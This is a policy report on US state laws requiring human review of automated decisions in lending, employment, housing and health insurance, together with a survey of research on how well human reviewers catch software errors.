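The words "commercially reasonable" replaced "technically feasible" in the 2024 act. The test is now whether providing a reviewer is worth the money, rather than whether a company can provide one. The attorney general's department adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that list the relevant factors: the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. According to a note for loan servicers in National Law Review (2026), a company that refuses review on this ground must give specific evidence. The rules also bring loan servicing and debt collection within the act.

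According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the attorney general must still issue an opinion and the department must file the rules with the secretary of state. The rules become final 20 days after publication, which will therefore probably be around the time the act takes effect.

### Who falls outside Colorado's act

The act covers less than its list of fields suggests. Insurers subject to a separate Colorado statute on algorithms automatically comply in their insurance business, although that statute addresses unfair discrimination, not individual review. Health plans, hospitals and doctors covered by the federal medical privacy law, HIPAA, are mostly exempt except as employers. A hospital that uses software to decide who qualifies for discounted care must tell patients how to ask for human review "where applicable". Schools may use their existing procedures for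 student records and appeals.

The list also includes public benefits, but the attorney general's department reads the act as not binding state and local governments. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports this reading from the department's cover letter of 6 October, which only encourages governments to comply voluntarily. The definition of a deployer, a "person doing business in Colorado", supports the department's reading. A private contractor that decides on benefits for an agency may still be a deployer.

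The act also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. A Colorado agency running a program like Michigan's MiDAS could therefore be outside the act both because it is a government body and because the program looks for fraud. Legislators usually exclude fraud detection so that criminals do not learn how it works. That concern supports limiting what the notice discloses, but it is a poor reason to deny review to someone the software has wrongly accused. A drafter could exempt the detection methods from disclosure and still cover any adverse outcome that follows from a fraud flag.

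### One enforcer and a period to cure

Only the attorney general can enforce the act's duties. A violation is a deceptive trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection law, which carries civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Someone who asks for review and gets none can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue under the act. The act preserves existing rights, such as the right to sue for discrimination. In a discrimination case, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer, and a contract cannot make one of them pay for the other's share.

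Before suing, the attorney general must give notice and allow 60 days to cure the violation, if a cure seems possible. A company that has ignored a request for review could cure that by carrying out the review, so it may face no penalty for ignoring a first request. The attorney general can skip the cure period for knowing or repeated violations, and the cure provision expires on 1 January 2030. From January 2028 the attorney general must also report each year how many cure periods the office offered and how many companies failed to cure in time. These reports should show whether companies are waiting for a warning before they comply.

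The legislature gave the department $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it needed an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. Only half of that year falls after the act takes effect, and the department already has consumer lawyers, but one part-time post is very little for overseeing a state's lenders, landlords and employers. This makes the record-keeping rules more important, because an official with little time can request a file more easily than investigate a company. For three years after a decision, deployers must keep the records needed to show that they complied with the act.

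### The xAI lawsuit

For now, the attorney general cannot enforce the act. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 act as unconstitutional, arguing that it compelled speech, regulated business outside Colorado, was too vague, and denied equal protection by exempting efforts to increase diversity. The U.S. Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. Because the legislature seemed likely to rewrite the act, the parties then asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines.

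The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado granted the request in its *Minute Order* (2026), dated 27 April. The order bars the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 act or opening an investigation, and it also applies to any replacement enacted in the same session, which includes SB 26-189. It covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a motion by xAI for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to file that motion. If the court counts from 19 November, the deadline is 17 December 2026.

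The order does more than delay enforcement because it applies based on when a violation occurs. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes violations during this period as protected from penalties and investigation. A landlord who refuses every request for review in January 2027 may never face a penalty, even if the state later wins the case. The order also has no end date if xAI never files its motion, which Moore & Van Allen consider possible. The attorney general would presumably have to return to the court to have it lifted.

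The order binds only the attorney general, but nobody else can enforce the act's duties. One plaintiff and one official could therefore agree to a pause that affects every tenant and borrower in the state. If the act had also let individuals sue, or had given a second agency some enforcement powers, the order would not have stopped them from enforcing the duties.

SB 26-189 may be harder to challenge in court than the act it replaced. It omits the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the exemption for diversity efforts, which xAI targeted in its equal protection claim and much of its speech claim. xAI could still object to the notices that developers and deployers must provide, to the act's reach beyond Colorado, or to vague terms such as "commercially reasonable". The duty to have a person reconsider a refusal is probably the hardest part of the act to challenge, because it regulates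 how a company makes decisions and compels little speech.

### California's privacy regulations

California's general rules come from a regulator instead of the legislature. The board of the California Privacy Protection Agency adopted them in July 2025 under the state's consumer privacy act, and businesses already using automated decision software have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply to for-profit businesses that have more than about $26 million in annual revenue or trade in personal data on a large scale. They protect employees and job applicants as well as customers.

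California's regulations cover decisions to provide or deny lending and financial services, housing, education, employment or contract work, and healthcare. The agency removed insurance from the list during drafting. The regulations apply only if software is used to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning that the business acts on the output without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they can interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Unlike Colorado's act, the regulations therefore do not apply when a person who meets these conditions uses a score to make the decision.

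A business covered by California's regulations on automated decisions must notify people before it uses the software and let them opt out. If someone opts out, the business must decide their case another way. This is the nearest American equivalent to the wording of the GDPR's Article 22, since it gives people a right not to be subject to the automated decision. Since Virginia's act of 2021, most state privacy laws have offered a weaker version, which lets customers opt out of profiling that feeds into significant decisions but usually leaves out employees and job applicants. Minnesota's act also lets people question the result and have the decision re-evaluated if it was based on inaccurate data.

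A California business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must consider the software's output together with any relevant information, and the business must let the person submit information for the review. An employer does not have to offer either the opt-out or the appeal if it uses the software only to assess whether an applicant can do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A similar exception covers assigning work and setting pay.

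California's rule lets the business choose between offering an opt-out and offering an appeal, and most businesses will probably choose the appeal. An opt-out requires a manual process for everyone who asks before the decision, including people the software would have approved, while an appeal requires a reviewer only for people who were rejected and then complained. The rule will therefore probably work much like Britain's Article 22C, even though it begins as a right to refuse automated decisions. That is a large loss for the people affected, because only an opt-out can prevent the software from wrongly rejecting them.

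The regulations also may not cover ordinary bank loans, even though lending is on their list, because the privacy act exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers. The exemption applies to most of what a bank collects from loan applicants. The agency and the state attorney general enforce the rules through fines and civil penalties, and individuals can sue under the privacy act only over certain data breaches.

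### California's No Robo Bosses Act

SB 947, which its supporters call the No Robo Bosses Act, combines a ban with a duty to review before the decision. According to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the governor signed it on 30 September 2026 and it applies from 1 July 2027. It covers private and public employers, but only their discipline and termination decisions. It leaves hiring, promotion and pay to the privacy regulations and anti-discrimination law.

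Under the act, an employer must not "rely solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. Because a manager's token approval could get round that ban, the act adds a duty for employers that rely "primarily" on an output. They must direct a person to corroborate the decision, and they may not use the output for the decision if that person cannot corroborate it or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. They could still dismiss the worker for other reasons.

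SB 947 lets the reviewer corroborate an output with personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's work, but also with the data that produced the output. If a warehouse dismisses a packer for low productivity because a faulty scanner missed half of her parcels, a manager could satisfy the act by confirming that her score matches the same scanner log. The U.S. Department of Labor closed this gap for unemployment claims by refusing to count a match against a second database as verification. A drafter borrowing from SB 947 should require at least one source from outside the system.

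The employer must give an employee dismissed in this way a separate written notice at the time of the decision. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output, and it must name a contact. On request, the employer must describe the employee's data that the system used. The act aims to prevent errors, but it gives the employee no right to answer the case before the decision or to appeal afterwards.

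SB 947's most useful feature for drafters is its rule on proof. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system to make a decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the review and notice rules. This puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence. It also partly makes up for the act's lack of a definition of "primarily relies" (National Law Review, 2026), because an employer that denies such reliance will need records showing what else it considered.

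The proof rule appears to contain a drafting error. It applies where a system was used to make a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", but the rest of the act concerns discipline and termination. Deactivation is the gig-economy term for cutting off a worker's account, and the legislature removed the term from the main provisions during drafting. An employer that dismissed someone could therefore argue that the burden doesn't shift. A court would probably read the clause to include dismissal, since the same sentence later mentions termination decisions, but an employee should not have to litigate the point.

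The digests of successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show what else changed. Earlier versions protected "workers" instead of "employees" and allowed them to sue for damages. They also let workers demand a copy of the last 12 months of their data, which later versions reduced to a description of the data. In April, the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) was still considering a bill that covered deactivation. The final act probably does little for most ride-hailing and delivery drivers, because California law generally treats them as contractors. The EU's Platform Work Directive, by contrast, was written for them.

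The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Prosecutors can also seek injunctions and punitive damages. National Law Review notes that employees have no standalone right to sue but may try to use the Private Attorneys General Act, a California law that lets workers seek civil penalties for breaches of the Labor Code. Without such suits, a $500 penalty is unlikely to persuade a large employer to pay for a real check of each dismissal.

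The act does not apply where a collective bargaining agreement explicitly waives it, sets pay and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management. A narrower exception covers systems required by federal law or by a binding federal contract on defence or aircraft development.

### What changed after the 2025 veto

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill by the same senator, Jerry McNerney, in October 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) already contained the ban on sole reliance and required human review, but it also required employers to notify workers about the software in advance. Digital Policy Alert lists a deadline of 1 April 2026 for notices about systems already in use, and a right to request 12 months of data.

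Newsom objected that the earlier bill's notice duty was unfocused and would cover harmless tools, and that the bill restricted employers' use of such software too broadly. He also wanted to see how the privacy regulations worked first. SB 947 does not require advance notice, and it requires notice after a decision only when the employer relied primarily on the system. It keeps the core of the review rule almost unchanged. Drafters facing similar opposition may find a narrow review duty easier to pass than a broad duty to announce every tool, but workers who never learn about a tool will find it hard to question how much the employer relied on it.

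### Denials by health insurers

State laws on health insurance are the strictest because they require a clinician to review a case before the insurer refuses care, whether or not the patient asks. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has been in force since January 2025. It applies to utilization review, in which an insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary. Software may assist, but it may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

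The ban applies only to decisions that can hurt the patient, so an insurer can still let software approve a scan in seconds. The human review must fit within existing deadlines, normally five business days for a request and 72 hours if it is urgent, so an insurer cannot use it as a reason for delay. The state's two health insurance regulators enforce the ban.

Arizona's HB 2175, in force since 1 July 2026, has a similar effect without mentioning AI. An insurer's medical director must individually review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. That wording covers a nurse's note or a contractor's report as well as an algorithm, and will not become outdated as technology changes. However, "solely" leaves room for token approval here too.

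Nebraska's LB 77, in force since January 2026, prohibits an AI-based algorithm from being the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Maryland's HB 820, in force since October 2025, follows California's wording. Texas has the broadest ban. Its SB 815 of 2025 prohibits a reviewer from using an automated decision system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly", although insurers may still use software for administrative support and fraud detection. Taken literally, the Texas rule would prevent a doctor from denying a claim partly because of a score, even after reading the whole file.

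Requiring a doctor's review does not guarantee much on its own. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 denials over two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, after software had flagged the claims. Cigna said that the process sped up payment for routine services and did not deny care in advance. A 1.2-second review would probably not meet California's requirement to consider the individual patient's circumstances, but a regulator would have to find out how long the reviews took.

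States cannot apply any of these laws to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, because the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) exempts those employers from state insurance law. About two thirds of American workers with employer health coverage are in plans funded this way. Their insurance card may carry the name of a company that state law regulates, but that company only administers the employer's plan.

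### Connecticut and Illinois

Connecticut rejected broad AI bills in 2024 and 2025 before passing an act in 2026. According to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), the duties in Connecticut's CART Act began to take effect on 1 October. One requires employers to disclose, in the advance notices of mass layoffs that federal law already requires, whether AI was involved. This gives the public useful information about AI and jobs, but it does not entitle laid-off workers to have a person reconsider their selection for layoff.

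Some older employment laws also do not require employers to have a person reconsider a rejected application. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of hiring software and a notice to candidates. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify people of AI use in employment decisions, and it forbids uses that discriminate.

A proposed Illinois law, HB 3567, would cover the public bodies that Colorado's act leaves out. It would prohibit state agencies from using automated decision systems for specified functions without continuous and meaningful human review. The bill will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless legislators pass it first. If its sponsors reintroduce it, they should specify that "continuous" review means examining each case, because an agency could otherwise read it as general monitoring of the system.

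### Federal attempts to override state laws

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to replace them. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the policy depends on Congress or on winning lawsuits. National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) says the efforts in Congress have "sputtered".

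The Colorado case was the government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law under the order, according to National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). In its public statement, quoted in Colorado Politics' *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026), the department attacked the exemption for algorithms meant to advance diversity, which the legislature has since removed. The department did not object to human review.

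In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the department had also supported xAI against a Minnesota law that bans software for making fake nude images. The judge refused a preliminary injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch, 2026, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The ruling therefore offers little guidance on whether a review law would survive.

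Drafters can still limit the damage from a lawsuit by putting the review duty in its own section, with its own definitions, so that it can survive if a court strikes down rules on bias or on what a model may produce. SB 947, unlike SB 26-189, includes a severability clause, under which courts are to keep the rest of the act if they invalidate one part.

| Law | Default rule | Trigger | Timing of review | Remedy |
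|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027; enforcement barred for now) | Allowed with notice | Output materially influences a decision in a covered field, with an adverse outcome | On request, after the decision, if commercially reasonable | Explanation, data correction, reconsideration; attorney general only |
| California privacy regulations (compliance from 1 January 2027) | Allowed with notice and an opt-out, unless the business offers a human appeal or another exception applies | Software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | On appeal, after the decision, if the business chooses that route | Decision by other means, or an appeal to someone who can overturn it; privacy agency or attorney general |
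| California SB 947 (from 1 July 2027) | Ban on sole reliance; corroboration if reliance is primary | Discipline or termination of an employee | Before the decision | Output not usable if uncorroborated; $500 penalty; Labor Commissioner or prosecutors |
| California SB 1120 (in force) | Ban on denial, delay or modification of care by software | Medical necessity | Before the decision | Regulator; the patient's ordinary appeals |
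| Arizona HB 2175 (in force) | Medical director must review each denial | Denial based on medical necessity, with or without software | Before the decision | Regulator; the patient's ordinary appeals |
| Nebraska LB 77 (in force) | Ban on an algorithm as the sole basis | Denial, delay or modification of care on grounds of medical necessity | Before the decision | Regulator; the patient's ordinary appeals |
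| Texas SB 815 (in force) | Ban on adverse determinations made wholly or partly by software | Adverse determination in utilization review | Before the decision | Regulator; the patient's ordinary appeals |

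## How well human reviewers catch automated errors

Legislators who require human review are counting on the reviewer to notice when the software is wrong. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a British government survey in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67 percent reported significant checking and 2 percent reported no oversight. The survey did not measure how many errors those checks caught. Researchers usually measure this by planting errors in the software's advice and seeing who accepts them.

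Results vary widely. Professionals who work on familiar cases and can check the facts themselves catch many errors, though rarely all. People who have no information beyond what the software used tend either to accept its decisions or to overrule them badly.

### Planted errors

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o available. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group averaged 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with only sound recommendations averaged 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Both averages include the three cases in which everyone had sound recommendations,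 so the gap on the other three was probably larger. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but the result depends little on the model because the researchers planted the errors themselves.

Consulting the software was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of physicians in both groups did so. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how such models work and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but it does suggest that reviewers will still miss many errors under a clause that requires them to be "trained".

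*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a lower rate among pathologists, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw the software's estimate. The study classed each estimate as above or below 25 percent. In 560 assessments, the pathologists switched sides to agree with the software 67 times, correcting their own mistake in 29 cases and giving up a correct judgment in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7 percent of all assessments, but the software was right in many of the 560, so the pathologists must have accepted a larger share of its wrong advice.

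Reviewers seem to catch more errors when they know the subject. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, followed wrong advice from an AI decision aid less than half as often as members of the public did (3.9 percent against 9.0). *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs.

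Expertise still only partly protects reviewers from automated errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 with a deliberately wrong suggestion from software. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The newer studies found smaller effects, but they used different tasks and measures, so they don't show that people have become better at resisting bad advice.

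These results support defining a reviewer's competence by the subject of the decision, rather than imposing a general duty to train staff in AI. California's SB 1120, for example, requires a clinician competent in the medical issue.

Nearly all of these experiments measured errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes these from errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the software did not flag it. A law that requires review only of adverse outcomes mainly addresses errors of commission, because the reviewer's task is to catch wrong refusals. But in child protection, a risk score that is too low may do more harm than one that is too high, because nobody visits the family.

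### Biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people recruited online to screen applicants for 16 kinds of job. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two either Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose. With no advice or even-handed advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated software favoured one group, they did too, up to 90 percent of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed them. "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," Wilson said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study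 finds* (2025).

The participants were not recruiters and had no stake in the result. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that showed how much of a loan they would repay. The professionals earned more if a person they chose had done well.

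Of these professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how it rated each characteristic.

The professionals followed the fair model and the generic model equally, but neither very much. Even when the software rated one applicant well ahead, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, which is close to chance. The recommendations still changed the results. Professionals deciding alone favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model led them to favour men and also tilted their choices against Italians. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight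 alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard software's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair model to favour the kinds of applicants they already preferred, and followed the generic model more often when it agreed with them. In interviews afterwards, 13 of them said they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective, and they did not seem willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know when they were supposed to override.

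Participants in the American experiment followed the software more closely than those in the other, probably because they were choosing among equally qualified applicants and had no reason of their own to depart from its recommendation. A reviewer in either experiment could not have found the discrimination by examining a single case, since picking one qualified applicant over another is always defensible. The discrimination only shows up across many decisions, so a statute meant to prevent it needs a test of results by group, whatever the statute says about review. New York City's required bias audit for hiring software is one such test.

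Wilson and colleagues tested one remedy aimed at the reviewer. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious links between ideas, in this case between race and social status. They were 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The gain is modest, and it would be odd for a law to require such a test.

### Missing information and automation bias

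The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw the same six facts about each applicant that the generic model used, so they could add only their own opinion of those facts.

Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk tool to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied their decisions when a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. The screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where rejecting its recommendation required a supervisor's approval. They missed some of the wrong scores, but they were better able to notice errors because they could read the caller's allegation and look up the family's history themselves.

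A law can address missing information by giving reviewers access to primary evidence and requiring them to consult it. The Allegheny study supports such a clause only indirectly, because it did not compare screeners who had the records with screeners who lacked them.

Drafters sometimes ask for an explanation of the output instead, but the evidence for this is weaker. *AI Consilium* (2026), in its review of trials of AI advice to doctors, describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they can reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task unaided. For example, a letting agent can check the court record if the explanation for a low tenant score is an eviction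 in 2023, but a loan officer told only that an applicant's "spending pattern" lowered a credit score has nothing to check.

Even a reviewer who has the whole file may read it with the software's answer in mind. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier experiments showing that people over-rely on a recommendation less when they are asked to decide before seeing it. A statute could require the reviewer to record a provisional decision before seeing the software's output. This would fit a law like Arizona's, under which a doctor reviews each denial before it takes effect. It would not work for review on request unless the deployer passed the case to someone who did not know that the software had already refused.

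A trial with 72 physicians who had all had AI training tested a remedy that takes less of the reviewer's time. The physicians evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived these ratings from the judgments of three other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit may be small.

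The corresponding clause would require the deployer to show reviewers the software's tested error rate and to mark doubtful cases. But the warnings can only cover errors that other software detects. A model that checked fraud flags against the same prorated wages would probably have given no warning for most of Michigan's false findings.

### Time, effort and blame

From 2014, job centres in Poland used 24 data points to score unemployed people and sort them into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. The third group, about 30 percent of the total, got little help in practice. The ministry intended the system as advice, and clerks could change the result. Early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they did so in just under 1 case in 100. The main reason was that they lacked time to consider the decisions in detail, but they also feared trouble with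 their supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

This override rate does not mean the clerks approved of the system. In an official evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. The rate also does not show how many wrong profiles the clerks let through, since nobody had counted the wrong ones. The clerks also entered the data, matching each person's answers to a list of set options, so a clerk who wanted a different result could presumably have chosen a different option without an override appearing in the statistics. The government decided to abolish the system by the end of 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have set the scope of the data.

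In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) studied the Polish clerks and argues that research on oversight has focused too much on the limits of human thinking. Policy, organisation, professional standards and the technology also shaped what the clerks did. This is fairly encouraging for drafters, because a statute can change caseloads or disciplinary rules more easily than it can change how people think.

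Lack of time is the most common complaint. Ben Green, a University of Michigan scholar who studies algorithms in government, said in 2025 that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to Hindi (2025), in *Green*. Cigna's doctors, at 1.2 seconds a denial, are the extreme case. The experimental evidence is limited. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the rate at which pathologists dropped a correct judgment stayed at about 7 percent under time pressure, but the resulting errors seemed to be larger. There were only 38 such cases, so the researchers relied on descriptive figures. A statute could cap the number of cases per reviewer or set a minimum time for each, but none of these studies tested a cap, and reviewers could easily meet a minimum time by leaving a file open.

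*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from AI if a correction took extra work. This supports a rule that accepting an output must take as many steps as rejecting it. Many systems make rejecting harder, as Allegheny's did when it required a supervisor's approval for some rejections.

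Fear of blame is harder to measure, but Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found evidence of it among judges deciding on bail. The judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, which is consistent with judges expecting less blame for following it if the defendant later caused trouble. If so, a recommendation can change a reviewer's decision without changing the reviewer's beliefs about the case.

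The Platform Work Directive addresses part of this problem by banning punishment of people who override the software, but agreeing with the software is still safe for them. A statute could provide that following an output does not excuse a decision that the file contradicts, and make the deployer liable. No trial has tested either rule.

### Overrides that make decisions worse

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured what happened when bail judges overrode an algorithm's recommendations. The data come from an American city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than random choice. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

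Most professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would have earned more by following either model every time. *AI Consilium* also reports that physicians using a language model did not reliably outperform the model alone in recent randomised trials. A high override rate is therefore no better a sign of good review than a low one. A law that sets a target for overrides, or treats frequent agreement as proof of token approval, could make decisions less accurate.

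A statute could require reviewers to justify each override by citing a fact that the software lacked or got wrong. It could also require the deployer to track how each reviewer's decisions turn out and tell the reviewer the results. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained that they got no such feedback. These requirements follow from the findings, but none of these studies tested them. Tracking outcomes also suits some decisions better than others, because a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

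Reviewers may become worse at catching errors as the software improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an earlier experiment with recruiters, Dell'Acqua found that those who worked with lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their own performance. The more experienced recruiters drove this effect. People presumably pay more attention to a tool they have caught making mistakes. If that holds, a reviewer who passed a seeded-error test when the software was new might fail it two versions later.

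### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued from the evidence then available that they have two flaws. First, people cannot do what the policies ask of them, and training and explanations do not reliably change this. Second, because the policies reassure legislators and the public even though they do not work, agencies can adopt faulty tools that they might otherwise have had to defend. When something goes wrong, the agency and its vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

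He proposed to put the burden on institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify why it belongs in the decision and show evidence that the people assigned to oversee it can do so. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Before switching on MiDAS, Michigan's agency would have had to explain how a program could judge intent, which it probably could not have done.

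The newer experiments mostly support Green's claim about ability, though experts on familiar tasks do better than one might expect from his work. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test because it concerns what agencies would have done without the requirement. Poland fits it reasonably well. The clerks formally had the last word, but in many areas the computer made the decision, and the unemployed had no right to challenge the decision.

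The best evidence against Green comes from another child-protection agency. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial there with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of the child entering foster care within two years. They looked at the score in at least 73 percent of those decisions and were free to ignore it. Children whose scores were available to the teams later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall.

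The workers did not choose which families to investigate by score alone. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers using the tool did better on both harm and equity than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to calculate how the algorithm would have done, because letting it decide alone was legally and practically impossible. They also found that the workers investigated fewer low-risk Black children than before, but they advise caution about that result because Black children made up only 4 percent of the sample.

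Several conditions probably explain why these teams succeeded where the bail judges mostly failed. The workers had information that the software lacked, especially the details of the current allegation. They understood what went into the score, and they discussed each family as a group. The gains were concentrated in the more complex cases, including those where workers had said they were uncertain. Grimon and Mills did not randomly vary these conditions, so drafters should treat them as the most likely explanation but not as proven to work.

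The trial also differed from what most review laws require, because the workers made the decision themselves and used the score as one more piece of information. They were not checking a decision that software had already made, so they had no earlier refusal to defend. The trial therefore supports laws that keep the decision with people, as Canada's directive does at its upper levels, more than laws that provide review on request.

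Another reply is to keep the duty to review and add a duty to show that review works. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control is effective, and warns that oversight without it could leave people worse off. This assessment is similar to the evidence Green wants from agencies, but it continues after adoption. It also addresses the problem that reviewers may pay less attention as software improves.

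Green's argument is weaker where the purpose of review is to give people a hearing, because that purpose does not depend on how many errors the official catches. However, a law with that purpose should not treat the official as a safeguard against error, or let an agency use a worse tool because a person will review the result.

His proposal also needs adapting for private companies, since no legislature or public meeting approves a landlord's screening software. A statute could require a company to test its reviewers on realistic cases before it starts using the software, repeat the test after major updates, and keep the results for the regulator. Under such a statute, a letting company could not rely on its managers' review as a defence if it had never measured whether they notice wrong scores.

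## Choosing between a ban, a duty to review, or both

Since reviewers miss many errors, a drafter has to decide whether to ban software from making a decision, require a person to check the software's decision, or do both. The choice affects who must act first, when a breach occurs, who has to prove it, and what the affected person gets. Most review laws use one of six clause patterns. The examples here use invented wording.

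### Six clause patterns

The GDPR's Article 22 is a ban with exceptions. A simpler version would be:

> A deployer must not issue an adverse outcome that software alone has decided, unless an Act authorises the decision and provides for human review.

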